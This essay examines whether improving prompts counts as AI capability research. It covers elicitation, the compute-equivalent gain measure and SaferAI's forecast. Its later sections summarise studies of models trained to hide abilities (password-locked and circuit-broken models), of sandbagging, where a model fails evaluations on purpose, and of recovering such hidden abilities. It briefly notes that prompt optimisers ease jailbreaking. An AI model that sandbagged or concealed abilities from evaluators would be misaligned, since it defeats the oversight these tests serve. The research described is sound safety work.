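# Do better prompts advance AI capabilities, and does that raise risk?

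## The argument that better prompts are capability research

A prompt is the text a language model receives when someone uses it. A model can fail a task with one prompt and solve it with another, without any change to the model itself. Some people who work on the risks of advanced AI conclude that searching for better prompts is capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, and that it deserves the same wariness as training a more powerful model. Others think a good prompt instead shows what a model could already do, and that it is safer to find this out early.

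### Models, prompts and elicitation

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Fine-tuning is further training on much less data, often to bring out particular skills. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

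A model's weights are fixed after training, and most users can influence the model only through the prompt. The prompt includes the request, any examples, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation.

Suppose someone wants to know how many boxes of pens a school should order. A bare prompt might be:

> A school needs 150 pens and has 27. Pens come in boxes of 12. How many boxes should it order? Reply with a number only.

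A better one might be:

> Example: A school needs 100 pencils and has 15. Pencils come in boxes of 10. The school needs 85 more pencils. 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, and it can only buy whole boxes, so it should order 9.
>
> A school needs 150 pens and has 27. Pens come in boxes of 12. How many boxes should it order? Work step by step, then give the number.

The right answer is 11, because the school is short by 123 pens and ten boxes hold only 120. Under the bare prompt a weak model may forget the 27 pens in stock, or round down to 10. The better prompt contains a solved example, and putting a few of these into a prompt is few-shot prompting. It also asks for the working, which is chain-of-thought prompting. The second change helps because each piece of text that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next piece: once "123" is on the page, the division has the right number to start from. (A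 leading model of 2026 will get this sum right either way. The example shows the form of a better prompt and says nothing about the size of the effect.)

Neither change alters the model's weights, though longer text costs more to process. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the running cost of chain-of-thought prompting at about ten times the original, and that of few-shot prompting at between five and fifty times in three cases, with no training cost for either. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to reason step by step at length before they answer, without being asked. Coding products such as Claude Code also use a harness, or scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools, manages the text in its context and runs it over many steps.

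Safety researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, a harness or light further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as aiming to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, which are the things it could do with suitable elicitation but does not do by default. Much of the dispute is over which of those two verbs applies, because "unlock" implies that the model already has the ability.

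Prompting does not always bring out an ability that a model has. *The Elicitation Game* reports experiments on models in which researchers had deliberately hidden an ability. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning could recover it from the type of model built to resist elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in ordinary use or testing and the best performance that elicitation could get from it. People call a large gap an overhang if someone could later close it quickly and cheaply. In his newsletter *Import AI 438*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) applied the term to hacking, where he saw capabilities that "continue to reveal themselves upon elicitation".

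### The five premises

The argument against prompt work developed mainly in forum posts by people who fear a catastrophe from AI. An early version, from 2023 or before, is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It responds to Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and had argued that holding back useful techniques slows progress now but makes later change more abrupt. The post objects that there is "no clear distinction between eliminating capability overhangs and discovering new capabilities".

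The post's main example is chain-of-thought prompting. For a few years, according to the post, hardly anyone knew the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model. Then it became public, and laboratories began to fine-tune their models to reason in steps, which made the models significantly more capable. One commenter asked what the basis was for the post's claim that the slow spread had "drastically" held back progress. A more recent post, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, draws the same lesson from later events, arguing that the prompt "let's think step by step" looked like harmless elicitation but led to reasoning models.

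Neither post lays out the argument step by step. The conclusion that improving prompts is capability research and does harm on balance requires something like the following.

1. Getting more from an unchanged model is a capability gain.
2. Better prompts do get more, across many tasks.
3. The gain adds to progress that would have come anyway.
4. More usable capability raises risk.
5. The safety benefits of the same work do not outweigh this.

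The first two premises are enough to classify work on better prompts as capability research. Concluding that the work is harmful requires all five, so a person can agree that it is capability research and still reject the claim that it is harmful.

Premise 1 is partly a matter of terminology, but people's attitudes depend on it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) complains that researchers commonly treat structured prompting as "a mere hack rather than genuine progress" until a method has a name and a record of success, as in-context learning (a model picking up a task from examples in its prompt) does. Unlike those researchers, Davidson and colleagues count prompting as progress. They class it as one kind of post-training enhancement, alongside tools, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers and preparing better data for fine-tuning, and they express the gains from all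 of these as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement.

Premise 2 needs to be tested by experiment, and the words "across many tasks" are important to it, because a prompt that helps with only one narrow task is not a concern. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that a technique that looks narrow may rest on a more general mechanism, so that a prompt for better philosophical reasoning would also improve messy reasoning of every kind. It calls this a crux and says that successful examples of narrow gains that did not carry over would be a reason to reconsider. The effect may also fade as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues that beyond a certain level of capability, elaborate instructions can get in a model's way. If so, premise 2 would have to be tested again for each generation of models.

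Premise 3 concerns timing. If someone else would have published the same technique a month later, the first publication brought it forward by a month. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* holds that this understates the harm, because progress compounds and a small early push grows into a large one. A commenter objected that steady exponential growth has no such consequence. Let capability C grow in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that multiplies C by 1 + g then brings every later level of capability forward by ln(1 + g)/k, regardless of when the discovery is made. If C doubles, for example, each later milestone arrives one doubling time sooner. On this model, one has to estimate how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The reply was that the post's curve was only meant to illustrate compounding, and another commenter thought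 that a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than an exponential, might behave differently.

An occasional objection is that an outsider's work is unlikely to matter beside the billions that companies spend. The post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* replies, at least to those who want to improve AI reasoning for safety's sake, that it is hard to believe all at once that such work is tractable, that it overlaps with general capability, and that the laboratories have already found everything easy. The post adds that openly released models may be easier to improve than the companies' best, and "pretty dangerous also".

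There are two different arguments for premise 4. The first is about misuse. Davidson and colleagues point out that an enhancement can make a model better at everything, including writing phishing emails, or can strengthen it in a single dangerous field, as when someone connects a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. By the estimate they cite, GPT-4's training took roughly $50 million of compute, which few organisations could afford. A prompt costs almost nothing, so many more people can extend what a frontier model does, perhaps in ways its developer did not foresee. The second argument is about time. Faster progress leaves less time for slow work such as campaigning for a pause or developing the technology to verify how others use their compute. This argument does not depend on anyone misusing the particular prompt.

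Premise 5 puts the argument at odds with some people who are also worried about AI risk. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a future in which humans hand most safety work over to AI systems. For that to go well, the systems must be "well-elicited" on open-ended work that humans cannot easily check, so the safety plan depends partly on better elicitation. The opposing post replies that weak judgement on messy questions holds back both alignment research and AI research in general, so fixing the problem for one would speed up the other. This side effect is called a capability externality, an increase in general capability that comes from work meant to improve safety. The post's standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models towards answers that people rate highly, which began as alignment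 work and made models more capable in general. Its author does not claim to be confident that this kind of work does net harm, only that it runs an unnecessary risk while other safety work looks equally promising.

### Four activities under one name

"Improving prompts" can mean at least four things, and it would be odd if the five premises held equally well for all of them.

By far the most common case is a user rewording a request because the first answer was poor. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, concludes that prompting skill lowers the threshold for productive use of AI. So premise 2 may well hold for that user on that occasion. Premise 3 looks weak here, since the improved wording usually stays in one chat and no laboratory learns from it.

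Once a researcher publishes a general prompting technique, such as chain-of-thought, anyone can copy it and a developer can train the next model on it. This is why the argument relies so heavily on the history of reasoning models. Keeping a technique secret would also be hard. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that even vague details can let others reproduce a method. However, not all published work on prompts aims at better performance. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* distinguishes prompt engineering from "prompt science", the use of prompts to study how models behave. Restricting only the engineering would be difficult, because a finding about what changes a model's behaviour often also shows people how to change it.

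A prompt optimiser is software that tries different wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best on examples, using a scoring method the user supplies along with them. Stanford's DSPy and Google's OPRO are early optimisers. In *prompt engineering*, a page of notes on his weblog, Simon Willison objected to the suggestion that one should "just" develop a scoring metric, which he called one of the hardest challenges in the field. An optimiser is therefore most useful where good answers are easy to recognise. Optimisers bear on premises 3 and 4 because they give people with no prompting skill the results of skilled prompting. *How to Ask the AI* notes that automatic optimisation also makes it easier to jailbreak a model, that is, to get it past its safeguards.

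Evaluators tune prompts to test what a model can do. The AI Security Institute wants to find the upper limit, reasoning that a skilled attacker will not stop at a simple query, so it instructs staff in a checklist to exhaust the prompt techniques that might raise performance. The safety benefit in premise 5 is the whole purpose of this work. Premise 2 needs extra care here, because repeated tuning can fit a prompt to the test questions and to nothing else. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver shows alternative prompts for the same planning task, asks whether a reviewer who saw one of them in a paper could tell how much he had fiddled, and admits that he himself could not.

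Evaluators also face the sharpest version of this complaint. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argues that evaluators either miss the relevant abilities and create false confidence, or end up doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". The AI Security Institute has published its checklist and wants the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities" to share elicitation practices. It sees this exchange as a benefit, but on Alfour's view it is how evaluators' work ends up advancing capabilities.

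## Whether drawing out an existing ability is a capability gain

People who disagree about premise 1 often agree about what happens when a prompt improves. They differ over the meaning of "capability", which has at least three meanings.

- *Potential* is what a model's weights could produce under some input.
- *Performance* is what a particular system does, where the system is one model together with its prompt, tools and harness.
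- *Practical capability* is what people manage to get from the model with the skill, time and money they have.

In the example of the school that needs 123 more pens, sold in boxes of 12, a weak model answers 10 with the bare prompt and 11, the correct number, with the better one. The model's potential has not changed, since the same weights would have given 11 a day earlier with the better prompt. Performance has improved, because the prompt is part of the system. Practical capability has improved for whoever found the prompt, and it improves for others once they copy it or a company puts it into the system prompt. So premise 1 is true of performance, usually true of practical capability, and false of potential. The claim that prompting only reveals an ability is about potential, so it is compatible with calling the result a gain in performance or practical capability.

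### Which sense matters for which risk

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a broad definition of the model's potential, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. A company that sells access but keeps the weights private can use a narrower definition. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs, and *possesses* it if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt. They note that this covers capabilities that paying users could misuse or a misaligned model could exploit, but not those that people could get by fine-tuning.

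For a finished product, performance matters more than the model's underlying ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that does well on a reasoning test may still be unreliable at planning or using tools, while one with several moderate abilities can act effectively in a suitable workflow. Testing the model on its own could therefore overstate or understate what the product can do.

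Premise 4, which links usable capability to risk, depends mostly on practical capability. A hacking ability that no user can draw out doesn't help a criminal, although a misaligned model might still use it. A prompt that draws it out and is copied by thousands of people does help criminals, even if the weights could have produced the same text all along. When a new prompt raises the score in a private test, the company learns that its earlier estimate was too low, but the model is no more dangerous than before, because the prompt adds to practical capability only if it spreads outside the company.

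### Why "some input" needs limits

A prompt can make a model do a task even if the model contains nothing specific to that task. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove an extreme case of this in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They construct a single transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) of fixed size, and show that for every function a computer can compute, some finite prompt makes this transformer compute it. The prompt contains a program for the function, written as elementary instructions such as moving one cell left or writing a 1. The transformer carries out these instructions and records each step as text, which it uses to reconstruct the current state of the computation. The proof concerns a network that they designed for the purpose, with exact arithmetic, and does not show that any trained model would follow such a prompt.

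Greenblatt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the prompt not effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single words from French to English, for example, they consider a prompt reasonable if it asks the model to imitate a professional translator, but not if it includes a French-English dictionary.

A definition of capability also has to limit the role of luck, because a program that prints random characters would eventually print a correct proof. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a right answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether a right answer lies within the range of responses the model can generate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts include a right answer about 63% of the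 time. The paper counts a question as within range if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. A prompt that raises p from 2% to 60% would greatly improve accuracy on a question that was already within range, and would make a useless model useful to someone who cannot tell which of a hundred answers is right.

*Potential* could also be defined by what is inside the model, without reference to prompts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model has the capability to add if any circuit within it performs addition, even if that circuit is inactive. On this view, "the ability was already there" means that the circuit already existed. This definition works better for addition than for something like research judgement, where it is hard to say what the circuit would be.

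### Four hard cases

Suppose the model writes "eleven boxes" and the scoring program accepts only "11". An instruction to use digits turns a fail into a pass. The instruction supplies none of the reasoning, and a person reading the answer gains nothing, but a program that places the order can now use the answer. Format instructions can also do harm. The bare prompt in the pens example asked for only a number, which stops the model from writing out its working.

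"Let's think step by step" is harder to classify. The phrase has 24 characters and contains nothing about the particular problem, so whatever method appears in the answer came from the model. The phrase adds computation, because each further piece of text the model writes takes another pass through the network. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers without intermediate steps cannot compute something as simple as parity (whether a string of digits has an odd or even number of 1s). In this strict sense, a model is more powerful when it writes at length than when it answers at once. It seems fair to credit the reasoning to the model and the extra computation to the prompt. The human contribution was to find the phrase, which anyone can now reuse.

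Now suppose the prompt reads, "Subtract the stock from the number needed, divide by the box size, and round up." Whoever wrote the prompt has supplied the plan, and the model only does the arithmetic. Few-shot prompting often supplies the plan too, as the solved pencil example shows the same three steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, separates the two contributions by measuring a model on a task with no help ("natural capability"), with the prerequisites correctly supplied ("intrinsic capability") and with false ones supplied ("resilience capability"). For the pens, one could give no method, the right method, and a method that says to round down. If a model went from 20% to 90% with the right method, its weakness was in planning. If it followed the false method and answered 10, the prompt was supplying the plan throughout.

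If a prompt contains "the answer is 11", the model only has to copy it. Changing the order to 200 pens would reveal this, since a model that is copying will still reply 11. However, a prompt can contain the answer and still require real work. If someone pastes in a supplier's 300-page manual and asks for the delivery time, the model has to find it in the text.

People who doubt that prompting reveals a model's own abilities can point to a more extreme case than a prompt that supplies a written method. Someone may spend weeks on a prompt for one benchmark, reading the model's failures and adding whatever it was missing. The objection is that the score is partly that person's work, so reporting it as the model's ability credits the model with what the person contributed.

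Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide a partial way to check. They ask how much information someone must add to a model's weights to reach a given score. Formally, the complexity of a task T at score δ, given weights θ, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score when it has access to the weights:

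C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Code that puts a fixed prompt before every question is a program of this kind, and so is code that fine-tunes the model on a few examples. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs and report upper bounds. By this measure, "Let's think step by step" adds almost nothing to what is in the weights, while a dictionary adds a great deal. But they count only the length of the finished program, not what went into producing it, and a single sentence could be the result of months of trials. A short prompt is good evidence that the ability was already in the weights, but finding that prompt may still have taken considerable human insight.

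The objection weakens the argument about risk less than it seems to. A prompt that works for only one problem changes little, because the next problem needs the human expert again. But if a written method works for ten thousand problems, anyone can copy it and use the author's insight without having that insight themselves. This raises practical capability, regardless of who deserves the credit.

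### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

It is easy to call an ability latent after a prompt has brought it out, so to test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose latent abilities they know in advance. The simplest way to get one is to hide an ability on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues did this by fine-tuning "password-locked" models to give strong answers when a password appeared in the prompt and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

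Hofstätter and colleagues built on this in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Besides password-locked models, they made circuit-broken ones, using a training method that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting drew out the hidden ability in both types of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning drew it out of the circuit-broken models.

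Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) have since tested several methods on the same two types of model, built from versions of the open model Mistral (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*). They used few-shot prompting with five examples, and prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening of the model's answer. They also fine-tuned either the whole model or a small add-on (LoRA). The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly. "Base" models had only pre-training before the locking, while "instruct" models were also trained to follow instructions.

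| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%. Prompting elicited twice as much from the password-locked base model as full fine-tuning did. On the circuit-broken base model, five examples did little better than guessing, while prefilling reached 61%. No method in the table worked well on the circuit-broken instruct model. Fine-tuning may have done poorly on the password-locked models because of small training sets. Parts of the study used as few as four demonstrations, and results varied widely from run to run.

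The same researchers also hid abilities with a prompt alone, by giving ordinary models an incentive to answer wrongly. Adding five examples to the prompt then raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Since the same technique helped one model and hurt the other, the failure of one good prompt is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

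Experiments that deliberately hide an ability in a model show that ordinary prompting can miss abilities a model has, and they let researchers test an elicitation method against a known answer. They are a poorer guide to abilities that nobody hid. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule for when to show its ability, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. They had also trained the hidden ability to a high standard, so it may be easier to recover than one that no developer aimed for. When they trained small models from scratch in the locked state, unlocking took two to four times as much data as for models locked by fine-tuning. These points suggest that natural latent abilities could be harder to recover by fine-tuning. They may be easier to recover by prompting, because a locked model has been trained not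 to show its ability, while earlier models failed to reason in steps largely because few people asked them to. The experiments also don't show how common latent abilities are. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial ones because they knew of only a few natural cases.

### When elicitation sets an upper limit

A successful prompt gives a lower limit on what a model can do. Safety evaluators look for the upper limit, which takes more evidence to establish. The evidence they need depends on whether they are worried about what people might do with the model or what the model might do on its own.

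When the concern is misuse by people, the evaluators stand in for the attackers. Their best result is an upper limit on what attackers could do with the model only if the evaluators know the same techniques and have at least as much skill, time and equipment as anyone likely to misuse it. The limit also holds only while conditions stay the same. When someone publishes a better prompting method, the evaluators have to test again, and retesting helps only if the company still controls the model and can restrict it.

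The other worry is that a model does worse in the test than it would in use. It may have learned to avoid harmful tasks, to imitate typical human performance, or to fail on purpose (sandbagging). Evaluators who rely on prompts have to list the plausible causes and explain why each can be ruled out. Fine-tuning on the task offers more assurance under certain conditions, which Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested in their experiments.

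- **The model must underperform on the training tasks as well as the test tasks.** Otherwise the training has nothing to correct. Training on problems from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even where each subject had its own password. But those models underperformed in every subject, and a model that failed only on one sensitive task might escape.
- **The training must favour the model's best work.** Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the locked models far short of what they could do with the password. The same could happen when a model's best methods are ones that no human can demonstrate.
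- **The training must then remove the fault.** Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the good ones, recovered most of the ability on code. It did worse on mathematics, where the weak starting behaviour produced too few right answers to strengthen.

The second of these conditions gets harder to meet as models overtake the people who would write the demonstrations. Without a trustworthy upper limit on what a model can do, people can be confident that it already had an ability only after a prompt has drawn it out. A new prompt leaves the model's potential unchanged by definition, but it can still reveal to everyone, including attackers, an ability that nobody knew about.

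### Post-training as elicitation

If prompting is elicitation, much of model training may be too. Post-training is what developers do to a model after most of its pre-training. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, interprets it as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour that the base model already has. The essay compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then find most of their improvement in adjustments during the year. Its example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of the pre-training stayed the same. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, holding that no post-training method, including chain-of-thought prompting, can elicit a capability the model did not acquire in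 pre-training.

Interconnects quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributing most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training, and few people would deny that those models were more capable than their predecessors. If bringing out latent behaviour by training is a capability gain, defenders of prompt work can't deny that prompting is one merely because it "only elicits" latent behaviour.

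Post-training still differs from prompting in that it changes what a model does under ordinary prompts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues roughly estimated the size of this effect. They typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance they could from pre-trained models on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. Training makes an ability easy to reach for every user, whereas a prompt helps only the people who have it.

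People also disagree about whether post-training only elicits abilities a model already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviour more likely from expanding the set of behaviours a model can reach, and argues that the choice of training method does not determine which of the two happens. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour it already had. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that format and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving with more data, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training only teaches format. Interconnects accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is often safer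 to assume that the model encountered them in pre-training. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can far outperform fine-tuning on millions of worked ones, which supports this assumption because it would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch.

This dispute is again partly about definitions, because the answer depends on how rare a behaviour can be and still count as present. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of reach when the chance of success is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* would count a question with a 1.5% chance as within range. Training that raised the chance from 1.5% to 80% would therefore create an ability by the first standard and draw out an existing one by the second, though users would benefit equally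 either way.

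## Expressing a prompt's gain as extra training compute

Even with an agreed definition of capability, benchmark scores alone can't measure how much a prompt adds, because five points on a mathematics test and five points on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into extra training compute, a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain. It puts a sentence in a prompt and a larger training run on one scale, which makes it the most explicit attempt to treat prompting as capability progress. Their data came from models of 2020 to 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, so their figures describe that period.

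### How the measure works

Training compute is a natural unit because models of the same design usually improve in a fairly regular way as developers use more of it. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
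3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have. Strictly, all the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer balanced model size and training data to get the most from the compute.

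Step 3 is the hard one because hardly anyone will train a new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. For example, GPT-3 came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the version with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) did better with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion version did with none. Since 175 / 6.7 is about 26, the gain was more than 26-fold. The exact gain is unknown because the GPT-3 paper included no larger version to compare.

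Published data often allow only a lower bound like this. Davidson and colleagues used the ratio as a rough estimate when the small model came close to the large one without beating it. They could fit a curve when a paper tested at least three model sizes.

Although the method gives a lower bound, it also favours high numbers. When several pairs of models qualified on a benchmark, the usual rule was to keep the pair with the highest ratio. That is reasonable if an enhancement is worth the same at every model size, but otherwise it selects the size at which the enhancement did best.

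### Prompting beside the other techniques

The table lists the two prompting entries with three from the paper's other four classes of enhancement. Toolformer is a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and similar tools. The verifier is a second model that rates 100 attempted solutions and submits the best. Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers.

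| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 in three cases |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Verifier | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
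| Minerva | About 5 on science benchmarks, above 67 on mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

On these figures, prompting compares well with techniques that need further training, but less well once running costs are included. A model's running cost per word grows roughly with its size, so the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 costs about 26 times as much to run as the 6.7-billion-parameter one. If solved examples multiply the small model's cost by 5, it is still far cheaper than the large model it beats, but if they multiply it by 50, it costs nearly twice as much.

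The gains also varied widely between tasks. On two other benchmarks, one testing everyday physical reasoning and the other question answering in conversation, few-shot prompting improved results only as much as about doubling training compute would. The chain-of-thought figure of 9 comes from comparing PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on tasks that included school mathematics problems. The gain was smaller on other mathematics benchmarks, but it was more than 67 on a puzzle about joining letters from several words.

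An appendix to the same paper gives a much lower estimate for chain-of-thought prompting. In results from newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. (On the eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the calculation produced a meaningless 0.05.) Davidson and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The newer tests involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, and the largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which would make extra compute look less useful than it is and the prompt more useful. The lower estimates seem the better guide to how much the prompt helped on an ordinary question-answering task, but the paper's summary table lists only the higher figure.

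### Why the same five points can be worth 4 or 316

As an invented example, suppose that accuracy on a benchmark rises by 8 percentage points each time training compute grows tenfold, and that a better prompt adds 5 points. Getting the same 5 points without the prompt would take 10^(5/8), or about 4.2, times as much training compute.

Now suppose a stronger model is tested on the same benchmark. It already answers most of the questions correctly, so another tenfold increase in training compute adds only 2 points. A prompt that again adds 5 points now has a gain of 10^(5/2), or about 316. In both cases, the prompt lets the model answer five more questions in every hundred correctly. The second prompt looks 75 times as valuable only because extra training now improves the score less.

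In general, if a prompt adds d points and a tenfold increase in training compute adds b, the prompt is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(d/b). When b is small, errors in measuring d have a very large effect on this multiplier. If the measured 5 points could really be anything from 3 to 7, the multiplier is between 2.4 and 7.5 on the steeper curve, which is still informative, but between 32 and about 3,200 on the flat one.

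Curves tend to flatten near a benchmark's ceiling, where many of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or wrongly marked. More training does little for such questions, but a prompt that explains what kind of answer the scoring program accepts might gain several points. The measure would then equate a formatting instruction with a training run hundreds of times larger. If the curve levels off below p*, no amount of compute reaches p*, so C′ does not exist. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, notes a similar problem with measuring how much money an AI agent needs to reach a fixed score, since the amount is finite only if the agent can reach that score.

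Davidson and colleagues had this problem with real data. For Minerva combined with majority voting, where the model submits its most frequent answer, a straight-line fit on one mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1,200,000. They took such implausible values as a sign that the line did not describe how performance scales. The measure also fails when no bare model can do the task, so they gave no figure for many scaffolds, such as programs that let a model browse the web or run code.

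### Other limits of the estimates

Even a sound estimate applies to only one benchmark. Five times the training compute would make a model somewhat better at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a gain of 5 does not mean an enhancement is as useful overall as five times the compute. They regard chain-of-thought prompting as one of the more general techniques, though it helps most with mathematics and reasoning.

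Selective reporting probably inflates the figures too. Researchers tend to test a technique they propose where it does well, and they are more likely to include a larger model if the comparison is flattering. Without that larger model, readers usually can't calculate the gain from the paper, so the survey may leave out weak techniques.

An enhancement can also help a large model more than a small one, as chain-of-thought prompting often did. The factor by which compute must grow to replace the prompt then differs from the factor by which the prompt lets a developer cut compute. In the invented example, suppose that the prompt adds 5 points now but would add nothing to a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and that the gain rises steadily in between. Replacing the prompt would take 4.2 times the compute, but a developer who relied on the prompt could cut compute only by a factor of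 2.4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, lets the gain vary with compute for this reason. It warns that a gain can seem to grow over the years only because developers are training larger models.

We also can't safely multiply the entries in the table together. The highest figures in the survey came from combinations of techniques, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that each added technique contributes less when several address the same task. They couldn't check this because few papers had tested techniques both separately and together. They asked for controlled experiments, with one family of models and benchmarks chosen in advance.

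METR (2024) later tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a set of fairly easy tasks to estimate how much modest extra work on elicitation could add. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains directly on a small version of GPT-2, using text-prediction error instead of a benchmark score. This avoids much of the problem of benchmark ceilings, but the experiment tested training algorithms, so it provides no figure for prompts.

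### SaferAI's forecast

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn the separate estimates into a trend. Working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, they wanted to know how quickly a model improves as people add new techniques to it after its weights have been released or stolen.

They first adjusted each gain to an imagined "average task". For chain-of-thought prompting, they had figures above 9 from the original study and around 1.5 from newer models, and settled on about 3. They then allowed for overlap between techniques by raising each new technique's gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. With a power of 0.5, adding chain-of-thought prompting (3) to few-shot prompting (26) gives a combined gain of 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45, compared with 78 from simple multiplication.

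To combine the five classes, they sorted the class totals from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and discounted each more heavily than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They chose M = 0.6, which they call arbitrary, partly by judging which results looked about right. With that value, the total grew roughly tenfold a year. With M between 0.3 and 0.8, a range they considered defensible, it grew by a factor of 4 to 40 a year. M affects the size of the total even more. Their last class totals, from 2023, were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Putting these into the formula gives about 1,200 with M at 0.3, about 45,000 at 0.6 and about 2.4 million at 0.8.

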